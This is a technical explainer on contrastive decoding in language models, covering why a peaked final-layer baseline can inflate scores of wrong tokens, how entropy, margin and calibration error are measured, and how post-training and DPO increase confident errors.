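# Overconfident final layers and intermediate-layer baselines in contrastive decoding

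## Layers, next-token distributions and contrastive scores

Contrastive decoding methods choose each next word of a language model's output by comparing two sets of predictions. The first comes from a better-informed source, such as a model with a relevant document in its prompt, and the second from a less informed one, such as the same model without the document. Words that are more probable in the first set than in the second get a bonus. The methods need no extra training, and researchers often use them to reduce factual errors.

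They can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) report a model's answers to the question "who played dumbledore after the first one died". The model correctly answered Michael Gambon from memory, and gave the same answer when its prompt included a passage stating that Gambon continued the role after the first actor's death. Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the memory predictions from the predictions with the passage, produced Richard Harris, the actor who had died. Tao and Agrawal had picked questions that the model answered correctly and confidently from memory. Over the first eight tokens, the top candidate led the runner-up by at least 0.8 in probability, which leaves every other candidate with at most 0.1 and nearly all of the vocabulary with almost nothing. Context-aware decoding probably chose Harris because the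 passage, which alludes to him without naming him, slightly raised his probability, and a small increase from almost nothing is proportionally large.

Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) had already described this mechanism in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, using their own example. With the documents, the model gives high probability to "Washington", "New York" and "Columbia", but without them it gives "Columbia" a notably low probability. The subtraction therefore raises the score of "Columbia", a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues called this a false positive and attributed it to the model's final layer, which can put almost all its probability on a few words. They proposed subtracting the predictions of a less certain layer instead.

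In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested six models on ordinary passages, which state the true fact. Context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the answers that plain sampling got right. A peaked memory distribution may not explain all of these errors, and working out how many it does explain requires a closer look at where the two sets of predictions come from.

### From hidden states to probabilities

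A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words ("unicorn" may split into "unic" and "orn"). At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

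h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the update that the layer computes from it. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, has 32 such layers. After the last one the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a large matrix, the output head. This gives one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

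p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This is why some papers write a contrast in logits and others in log-probabilities, and both rank the tokens identically. With natural logarithms, the difference is measured in nats. A difference of one nat makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 4.6 nats makes it about 100 times as likely.

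Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Four cases with a vocabulary of only four tokens show the range.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.97, 0.029, 0.0009, 0.0001 | 0.14 |

The maximum entropy is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 nats for a real model with 50,000 tokens. The last two rows are both peaked and have nearly the same entropy, but the fourth token is 100 times less likely in the last row than in the row above it, a drop of 4.6 nats in log-probability. Changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens have little effect on entropy, but the full change in log-probability carries over when a method subtracts log-probabilities.

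### Reading out an intermediate layer

Because every layer adds to the same running hidden state, nothing stops a researcher from taking that state halfway up the stack and feeding it to the output head as if it were the last:

p_ℓ(y) = softmax(W · Norm(h_ℓ))

Here W is the model's own output head and Norm is its final normalisation. This is the early-exit readout, which interpretability researchers call the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues describe it as equivalent to setting the updates of all remaining layers to zero. One reason it works without retraining, according to *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a paper on contrasting layers, is that the additive connections make hidden states change gradually.

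The readout gives a complete next-token distribution for each layer, with its own entropy and most probable token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) applies the readout to models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. It computes, for each layer, the log-odds that the model would answer "Yes" if decoding stopped there.

Papers differ on whether they apply the normalisation to the hidden state before the output head. Qiu and colleagues' formula omits it. Without this step, the size of the hidden state affects the entropy, because shrinking all the logits by a common factor flattens the distribution.

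A flat readout is also ambiguous. The hidden state may not yet favor any token at that depth, or it may encode a clear preference in a form that the output head cannot decode. The second does happen, since Belrose and colleagues found that the readout fails to produce plausible predictions for several model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### The contrastive score

Researchers were already contrasting distributions in this way before 2022: Qiu and colleagues point to DExperts, a 2021 method for keeping a model's text non-toxic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, then formalised the idea as a method for open-ended text generation. They compared a large model with a small one of the same family, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so tokens that the large model favours much more than the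 small one should be the better continuations. They ranked tokens by the plain log-ratio, within a shortlist of tokens that the large model finds plausible:

log p_scored(y) − log p_baseline(y)

The method subtracts the baseline distribution from the scored distribution, which in this case is the large model's.

Most later methods use a weighted version:

s(y) = (1 + β) log p_scored(y) − β log p_baseline(y)

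This can be rearranged as the ordinary score, log p_scored(y), plus β times the log-ratio, so the contrast strength β sets how much the log-ratio raises or lowers the ordinary score. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) describes the two extremes. At β = 0, the baseline has no effect and decoding is ordinary. As β grows without limit, the choice tends towards the token with the highest plain log-ratio. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the weighted form as the general definition and applies it to contrasts between models, prompts or layers.

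Context-aware decoding, the method in the Dumbledore case, comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Their motivating example shows what the subtraction is for. A document in the prompt lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, yet LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many there were, in part because its training data are out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives these probabilities:

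| Token | With document | Without document | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 1 | Plain log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.69 | −1.16 | −0.47 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 1.39 |

Ordinary decoding picks "Two". But the document has made "Three" four times as likely as before, so any β above about 0.12 puts it first. The method does help when the document and the model's memory disagree. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a deliberately substituted answer, Shi and colleagues raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%.

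Context-aware decoding makes the same adjustment when the document and the model's memory agree, because its formula has no term for whether a correction is necessary. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about how often France has hosted the Summer Olympics. An older document and the model's memory both give two, but context-aware decoding still shifts the distribution enough to produce an invalid answer.

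Lee and colleagues measured how much of the contrast remains in such cases. They replaced the passage in the prompt with one from another example and recorded how far the log-probability of the model's sampled tokens fell. The drop was several nats for passages that contradict the model's memory, and the median drop was only 31% smaller for the original passages, which state the memorised answer. Most of the adjustment therefore remains when there is nothing to correct.

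### The two roles of the final layer

The general score leaves open where the two distributions come from, and the final layer can supply either of them.

| Method | Scored distribution | Baseline distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | final layer of a large model | final layer of a small model |
| Shi and colleagues | final layer, with the document | final layer, without the document |
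| Qiu and colleagues | final layer, combined over several documents | highest-entropy candidate layer, without documents |
| Chuang and colleagues | final layer | earlier layer, same prompt |

In retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system supplies documents for the prompt, the usual baseline is the final layer's next-token distribution without those documents. If that distribution is very peaked, nearly every token except the top one has a tiny probability. When one of these low-probability tokens becomes somewhat more likely with the documents, the contrast raises its score sharply, whether or not the documents support it. The contrast can therefore introduce an error where the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

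Layer-contrast methods such as DoLa subtract an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's under the same prompt. If the final layer puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token, the subtraction may not correct the error. The weighted score ranks the right token above the wrong one only if the earlier layer prefers the wrong token by an even larger log-probability gap than the final layer does, which is impossible if the earlier layer's distribution is flat.

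A less certain intermediate layer can be a good baseline for retrieval but of little use for correcting a confident mistake in the final layer, so success in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### Peaked and overconfident

The literature calls both problems overconfidence, which blurs the distinction between peaked and overconfident distributions. A distribution is peaked if it puts nearly all its probability on one or a few tokens. It is overconfident if the probabilities it gives its predictions are higher than the rate at which those predictions are correct. Unlike peakedness, overconfidence can't be detected from a single distribution, only by checking many predictions against the truth.

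A sharply peaked distribution can be harmless. In an example from Li and colleagues, both models assign a probability of about 0.99 to "orn" after "unic". If predictions made at 0.99 are correct 99 times in 100, the distribution is calibrated, however low its entropy.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harmful kind. It compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, on 22,267 factual questions. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, and 1,885 of them (97%) were right. The post-trained version gave 6,908 such answers, and 5,140 (74%) were right. Both groups of answers are peaked, but only the second is overconfident. The expected calibration error, which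 is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by bin size, rose from 0.042 to 0.400 after post-training.

Qiu and colleagues use "overconfident" to describe the shape of the final layer's distribution, which gives extremely low probabilities to most words and very high ones to a few. For a baseline, this shape is what matters, because subtracting a peaked distribution inflates the scores of tokens it nearly excluded, even when its top token is correct, as Gambon was. When the final layer is the distribution being scored, accuracy matters too, because a peaked prediction needs no contrast if it is correct but is the hardest kind of error to change if it is wrong.

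## Measuring how peaked the final layer is, and why it becomes so

Three measurements describe the shape of a single next-token distribution: its entropy, the margin between its two most probable tokens, and the log-probabilities of the very unlikely tokens in its tail. A fourth, calibration error, compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes over many predictions. These measurements can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

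### Entropy, margin and tail

Entropy covers the whole vocabulary, and with the early-exit readout a researcher can compute it after every layer and plot it against depth. A distribution with entropy H is as spread out as exp(H) equally likely tokens, so 2 nats corresponds to about seven tokens. As the earlier four-token examples showed, it is nearly blind to the tail. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) also uses a generalisation, Rényi entropy, in which the order r sets how much the tail counts:

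H_r = log(Σ_y p(y)^r) / (1 − r)

As r approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. A smaller r gives unlikely tokens more weight, and as r grows without limit, only the top token matters.

The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, which equals the log-probability gap between the top two tokens. At a margin of 4, the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. Everything below second place is invisible to it. Two distributions from the earlier entropy table and a new one show how the measurements come apart:

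| Probabilities | Entropy | Rényi entropy, r = 0.5 | Margin | Lowest log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 4.57 | −4.61 |
| 0.97, 0.029, 0.0009, 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 3.51 | −9.21 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0 | −6.91 |

The second distribution is more peaked than the first by entropy but less peaked by margin. The third has a margin of zero, although it gives almost no probability to half of its vocabulary. A large margin also doesn't guarantee a high top probability. If 100 tokens tie for second place, each with a log-probability 4 nats below the top token's, the top token has a probability of only 0.35.

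The same thing happens in real models. Huang and colleagues measured the first answer token in successive versions of Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, cut the average entropy from 3.15 to 1.98 nats. The average margin fell only from 1.59 to 1.47, so measuring the margin alone would have missed the drop in entropy.

The tail of the distribution matters most for contrastive decoding because the score subtracts β times each candidate's own log-probability under the baseline, so no summary of the distribution can replace the individual values. Huang and colleagues found that when the post-trained Mistral-7B made a confident error, the right answer's first token was on average 9.79 nats below the top token, or about 18,000 times less likely. In Qwen3-8B the gap was 10.42 nats, or about 34,000 times. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the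 right token still had a median rank of 6 in Mistral-7B and 5 in Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, the median ranks were 42 and 16. Of the tokens ranked second to fifth, 27% in Mistral-7B were punctuation or meaningless fragments of words, and 39% in Qwen3-8B were single-character fragments, so many of the tokens just below the top one were not rival answers.

### Calibration error

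Expected calibration error, the size-weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, has this formula:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here N is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, acc_m the share of those that are right and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into two bins:

| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
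|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.132 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The calibration error is 0.152. The first bin is overconfident and the second slightly underconfident, but both add to the total because the formula uses only the size of each gap.

Calibration error is the only one of the four measurements that depends on whether the model's answers are correct, and it doesn't measure how peaked the distribution is. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40% of the time has zero calibration error, as does one that gives every answer 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, but only the second would make a dangerously peaked baseline. Calibration error doesn't track accuracy either. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a 110-layer image classifier is more accurate than a 5-layer one but far too confident, while the 5-layer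 network's average confidence closely matches its accuracy.

The shape measurements carry a little information about errors, even among very confident answers. Huang and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95, and tested how often a wrong answer looked less certain than a right one on each measurement. Guessing would score 0.5. Final-layer entropy scored 0.69 in Mistral-7B and 0.73 in Qwen3-8B, the top probability 0.66 and 0.72, and the margin 0.61 and 0.70. Entropy probably does best because it reflects some of the probability outside the top two tokens, but even its scores are too low to separate the two groups reliably.

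### Base models and post-trained models

The earlier figures for Qwen3-8B come from Huang and colleagues, who tested five model pairs with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The models decoded greedily, and a program checked the answers against lists of accepted names. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more.

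| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

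Grading mistakes do not explain the rise. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had produced them, and confirmed that 493 of the answers were wrong.

The ratios combine changes in how often the final layer is peaked and how often its peaked answers are wrong. Mistral-Nemo-12B gave 1,746 answers at 0.95 or above before post-training and 5,326 after, about three times as many. The share of those answers that were wrong also roughly tripled, from 3.2% to 10.5%.

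The paper's tables disagree, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. The base Mistral-7B makes 97 confident errors in the main comparison but 63 in a later experiment on the same questions. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main comparison (from 52.3% to 41.6% for Mistral-7B) but rises in the breakdown by question set. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B, that breakdown lists calibration errors of 0.268 and 0.215 on the two sets, while the main comparison lists 0.400. Pooling two sets in the same bins can't produce an error above the larger of the two, so the 0.400 must come from a different run or prompt. Confident errors and calibration error rise steeply after post-training in both versions of the results, so the direction of the change is much more reliable than the exact ratios.

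Prompt format is an obvious alternative explanation. Post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and base models do not. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave post-trained models the bare question:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
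| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the change in weights matters. The paper attributes most of the increase to the weights, but these counts do not support that, because removing the template eliminates 49% of the added errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The control is also imperfect, since the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked.

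Other work supports both halves of this reading. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) elicited confidence in three ways and found instruction-tuned models worse calibrated than base models, with or without a chat template. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same loss of calibration after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, even where accuracy improves. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The prompt's format, and not only the choice of layer, can therefore change how peaked a retrieval baseline is.

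Huang and colleagues followed the publicly documented TÜLU 3 versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B through every stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

| Stage | Confident errors | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
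|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| Preference optimisation | 621 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length does not explain the trend. Length does distort the number of confident errors in the Mistral-7B series, where the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences. Those sentences included ordinary words with several possible alternatives, which lowered the model's average confidence. It made only 13 confident errors, compared with the base model's 186, even though its first-token entropy had fallen by 37%.

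### Where in the stack the peak forms

To find where this confidence arises, Huang and colleagues applied the early-exit readout, including the final normalisation, to every layer of Mistral-7B at the first position of the answer. They compared confident right answers with confident errors, using 500 of each from the post-trained model. For the base model, they used 500 right answers and all 97 errors.

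Through layer 26 of 32, the margin stays at or below 0.3 and the entropy above 2 nats. From about 85% of the depth, the margin climbs past 4 within three layers and the entropy falls almost to zero. The top token also stops changing late, on average at layer 28.4 for errors and 27.3 for right answers in the post-trained Mistral-7B. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, it stops changing at about layer 35.3 for both.

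Huang and colleagues selected both the right and the wrong answers for a final confidence of at least 0.95, so every curve has to end with a large margin. The curves for right answers rise just as steeply as those for wrong ones. The profile therefore doesn't show that the earlier layers were suitably cautious and that the last few spoiled the prediction. If trusting the earlier layers would weaken the false answers, it would weaken the true ones by about as much.

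Their own probes suggest the opposite. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's confident answer is right. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing, the probes for the base Mistral-7B scored 0.74 at layer 8, 0.75 at layer 16, 0.78 at layer 24 and 0.81 at layer 31, so the hidden state becomes slightly more informative about errors with depth. A contrast between layers would also have to rank the right answer first, which is harder than detecting an error.

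Selecting for high final confidence also leaves out answers whose confidence the last layers reduced below the threshold. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) observed such reductions in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake and computed calibration error after each layer. In the 32-layer models, the answer emerged around layer 22, confidence then overshot accuracy, and the final layers lowered confidence again. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B ended with 87% accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.016. The correction was less complete on a harder dataset, where the three models ended with calibration errors between 0.173 and 0.289. When the articles were rewritten in the style of other publications, accuracy on the first dataset fell to chance or below, while confidence stayed near 0.95.

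*HyperLens* (2026), by contrast, reports that confidence rises steadily through the deeper layers in all its cases. It decodes hidden states using a few transformer layers, so the readouts are not directly comparable. The layer where the rise begins is stable across datasets but varies by model, from around layer 10 in two models to around layer 30 in another. The 85% mark is therefore better treated as a finding about particular models and questions than as a general property of transformers.

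An intermediate readout can be flatter than the final layer and still be overconfident. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studies recursive language models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and measures the temperature by which the logits must be divided to correct the readout at each depth. A temperature above 1 means that the readout was too sharp for its accuracy. The temperature is between 1.38 and 1.63 at every reduced depth and about 1.00 at full depth, but in models trained at varying depths it stays near 1 throughout. This suggests that the output head is calibrated for the depths at which it was trained. These temperatures do not show whether an intermediate readout is useful for predicting the next token.

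### Why preference training keeps widening the margin

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, which is a proper loss, meaning that on average it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO's loss is not proper. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this difference to explain why, among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the base and fine-tuned versions were less so. In the same experiments, however, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

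Huang and colleagues work out what DPO does instead. Each training example has a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Training compares the model with a frozen reference copy of itself:

Δ = log[p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − log[p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)]

loss = −log σ(λΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant λ controls the strength of the preference term. (The DPO literature calls it β, but here β is the contrast strength.) The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −λσ(−λΔ). This is negative for every finite Δ, so a model that already prefers the right response by a wide margin can still reduce its loss by preferring it more. With λ = 0.1, the size of the slope falls from 0.05 at Δ = 0 to 0.027 at Δ = 10 and 0.0007 at Δ = 50. Huang and colleagues conclude that, for facts the reference model lacks, training drives the margin between the top two tokens towards infinity and the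 entropy towards zero. They propose capping Δ during training.

The slope alone does not establish this conclusion, because Δ compares two whole responses, not the top two tokens at one position. Training can increase Δ just by making the rejected response less likely. The effect on the rest of the distribution depends on the softmax. Two other works supply this missing step, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it raises the logit of each other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

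Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises the last one. A step of size one on the logits changes them by +0.6, +0.3, +0.09 and −0.99, which makes the new probabilities about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The logit margin between the top two tokens grows from 0.69 to 0.99, and the third token loses about a third of its probability even though training did not penalise it. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole responses, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that with continued DPO training even the preferred response can lose probability. Probability then concentrates on whatever was already likely, which may be a wrong answer.

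A slope that never vanishes also doesn't determine how much the margin will grow in a real training run. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with standard DPO for ten epochs (passes through the data). The margin rose from 3.61 after the first epoch to 4.51 after the last. Confident errors peaked at 2,409 after the eighth epoch and then fell to 2,137, so they did not simply follow the margin. In Qwen3-8B, the margin stayed at about 2.2.

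The argument also does not show which layers change in response. The derivation ends at the final logits, but these depend on the output head and every earlier layer, all of which gradient descent can adjust. The claim that the model responds by enlarging its final logits is an added assumption. Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that earlier layers change too. At layer 16 of 32, post-trained models already have lower entropy than base models, by 2.72 standard deviations. *DiCal* (2026) likewise attributes overconfidence after post-training to drift in the intermediate layers as well as in the output. A baseline from the middle of a post-trained model may therefore be flatter than the final layer but still be affected by post-training.

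### Final-layer neurons that lower confidence

The final layer also contains components that make its distribution less peaked. Each layer ends with a block of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small group called entropy neurons, which add large vectors that have almost no direct effect on any logit.

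Entropy neurons can make the output distribution less peaked because some directions of the hidden state have almost no effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small, whose output head turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, has about a dozen such directions, and its entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. Writing to them makes the hidden state larger. The final normalisation then scales the whole state back to a standard size, which shrinks the part that does affect the logits. All the gaps between logits shrink together, as they would at a higher temperature.

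For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. If an entropy neuron halves the logits to 3, 1.5 and 0, the probabilities become 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The tokens keep their order, but the least likely one is about 17 times as likely as before. This is a large change for a baseline because it halves the log-probability gap between the most and least likely tokens.

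Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once with the normalisation scale free to adjust and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect of replacing the activation, and sometimes most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama-2-7B, one of the models Qiu and colleagues used for retrieval.

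The neurons appear to work as a hedge. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is clearest in repeated text, where the model can copy the next token from earlier and becomes very certain. The researchers repeated 100-token passages and, during the repeat, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%. A second group, token frequency neurons, shifts the distribution towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. Unlike entropy neurons, these act on the logits directly and can change how individual tokens rank.

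Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, so a readout from any earlier layer misses their correction, which may be one reason intermediate readouts can be too sharp for their accuracy. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) examined whether post-training makes models overconfident by disabling these neurons. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the base and post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights, so the paper concluded that the neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

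That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully support it. Du and colleagues compared weights and did not switch any neurons off, so a neuron with unchanged weights could still be less active after post-training. Their search also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B, unlike those of GPT-2, have smaller weights than other neurons, so the search may have missed some entropy neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

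In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism by replacing the variable scaling in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant, fine-tuning the model as they went. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons then had no measurable effect on the loss. Average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and calibration error rose to 0.034 from about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues think that disabling the entropy neurons does not fully explain this increase in overconfidence. They suggest that other parts of the network also became worse at representing uncertainty, because their inputs vary more without normalisation.

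## How a peaked baseline rewards the wrong token

### False positives and false negatives

A token can have the highest log-ratio while being almost impossible under both distributions. In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, the correct continuation of a prompt is "1961", and their large model gives that token a probability of 0.1. It gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small model gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is about 37,500, which is a log-ratio of 10.5 nats (the paper prints 10.6), far above that of any sensible continuation. Li and colleagues call it a false positive when the contrast rewards an implausible token like this.

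They call the opposite failure a false negative. In the earlier example of "orn" after "unic", both models give the token a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is only 0.0006. Bad continuations easily score higher, so the contrast demotes a token that both models predicted correctly.

Both failures occur because no probability can exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio is at most −log p_baseline(y). This limit is 0.01 nats for a token with a baseline probability of 0.99, and 30 nats for one with a baseline probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. A peaked baseline therefore prevents its top token's log-ratio from rising much above zero, while nearly every other token can have a large one.

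Li and colleagues tested how much damage this does by ranking tokens on the log-ratio with no filter, using GPT-2 XL as the large model. The MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The weighted score is less vulnerable to this problem because it still includes the token's ordinary log-probability. The large model puts "NetMessage" 17.3 nats below "1961", so β would have to exceed 1.6 for "NetMessage" to overtake it, even if "1961" earned no bonus. When β is modest, the risk comes from wrong tokens that are already somewhat plausible, such as the name of another actor.

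### Subtracting the model's own memory

In context-aware decoding, the baseline is the same model without the document, and the runs with and without it both continue from the text generated so far. (Shi and colleagues call the contrast strength α, a letter that here belongs to the plausibility constraint.) Written in probabilities, the method multiplies each token's probability with the document by a correction and then rescales the results to add up to one:

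p_new(y) ∝ p_with(y) · [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^β

Shi and colleagues point out that if the document doesn't change any token's probability, every ratio is 1 and the method has no effect at any strength. But a real passage nearly always changes some probabilities, if only by making the words it contains more likely. Both runs continue from the same text, so a single wrong token can decide the whole answer. For example, once the contrast selects "Richard", both runs must complete an answer that starts with "Richard".

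Li and colleagues' baseline was a much smaller model, which usually has less knowledge to be confident about. In context-aware decoding, by contrast, the baseline has all the knowledge of the model it corrects, so it can be just as confident on a familiar question. According to Qiu and colleagues, such a peaked final layer can "erroneously amplify external knowledge".

Shi and colleagues' results may show this effect. On ordinary Natural Questions items, where the document states the true answer, context-aware decoding improved six of their eight models, but the two FLAN-T5 models' scores fell from 81.8% to 80.3% and from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to FLAN-T5's training data, which included these questions. A model that has trained on a question probably has a very peaked distribution for it even without the document, which is the case Qiu and colleagues warn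 about. The two models also had the least room for improvement, so the result is only suggestive.

### The gap condition

How peaked does a baseline have to be before it causes an error? Take a right token C and a wrong token F, and suppose that the scored distribution already ranks C first. F overtakes C when its weighted score is higher:

(1 + β) log p_scored(F) − β log p_baseline(F) > (1 + β) log p_scored(C) − β log p_baseline(C)

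Moving the baseline terms to one side and the scored terms to the other gives

β · [log p_baseline(C) − log p_baseline(F)] > (1 + β) · [log p_scored(C) − log p_scored(F)]

Each bracket is a log-probability gap between C and F. Writing them as G_baseline and G_scored, and dividing by β, the condition is

G_baseline > ((1 + β) / β) · G_scored

The multiplier on the right falls quickly as the contrast gets stronger.

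| β | (1 + β) / β |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |

For F to outscore C, the baseline's gap between them has to be more than five times the gap in the scored distribution at β = 0.25, but only more than 20% larger at β = 5. When the gaps are written as probability ratios, the multiplier becomes an exponent. If C is 18 times as likely as F with the document, then at β = 1 F outscores C when C is more than 18², or 324, times as likely as F without the document.

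An example with invented numbers shows what this means for the choice of layer. With the document, C has a probability of 0.90 and F has 0.05, a gap of 2.89 nats. At β = 0.25, F therefore needs a baseline gap above 14.45 nats. Suppose that the final layer without the document gives C 0.97 and F 10⁻⁷. The gap is 16.09 nats, and F wins:

score(C) = 1.25 · log 0.90 − 0.25 · log 0.97 = −0.12

score(F) = 1.25 · log 0.05 − 0.25 · log 10⁻⁷ = +0.28

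The document raised the probability of F by a factor of 500,000, but only to 5%, well below the probability of the right answer.

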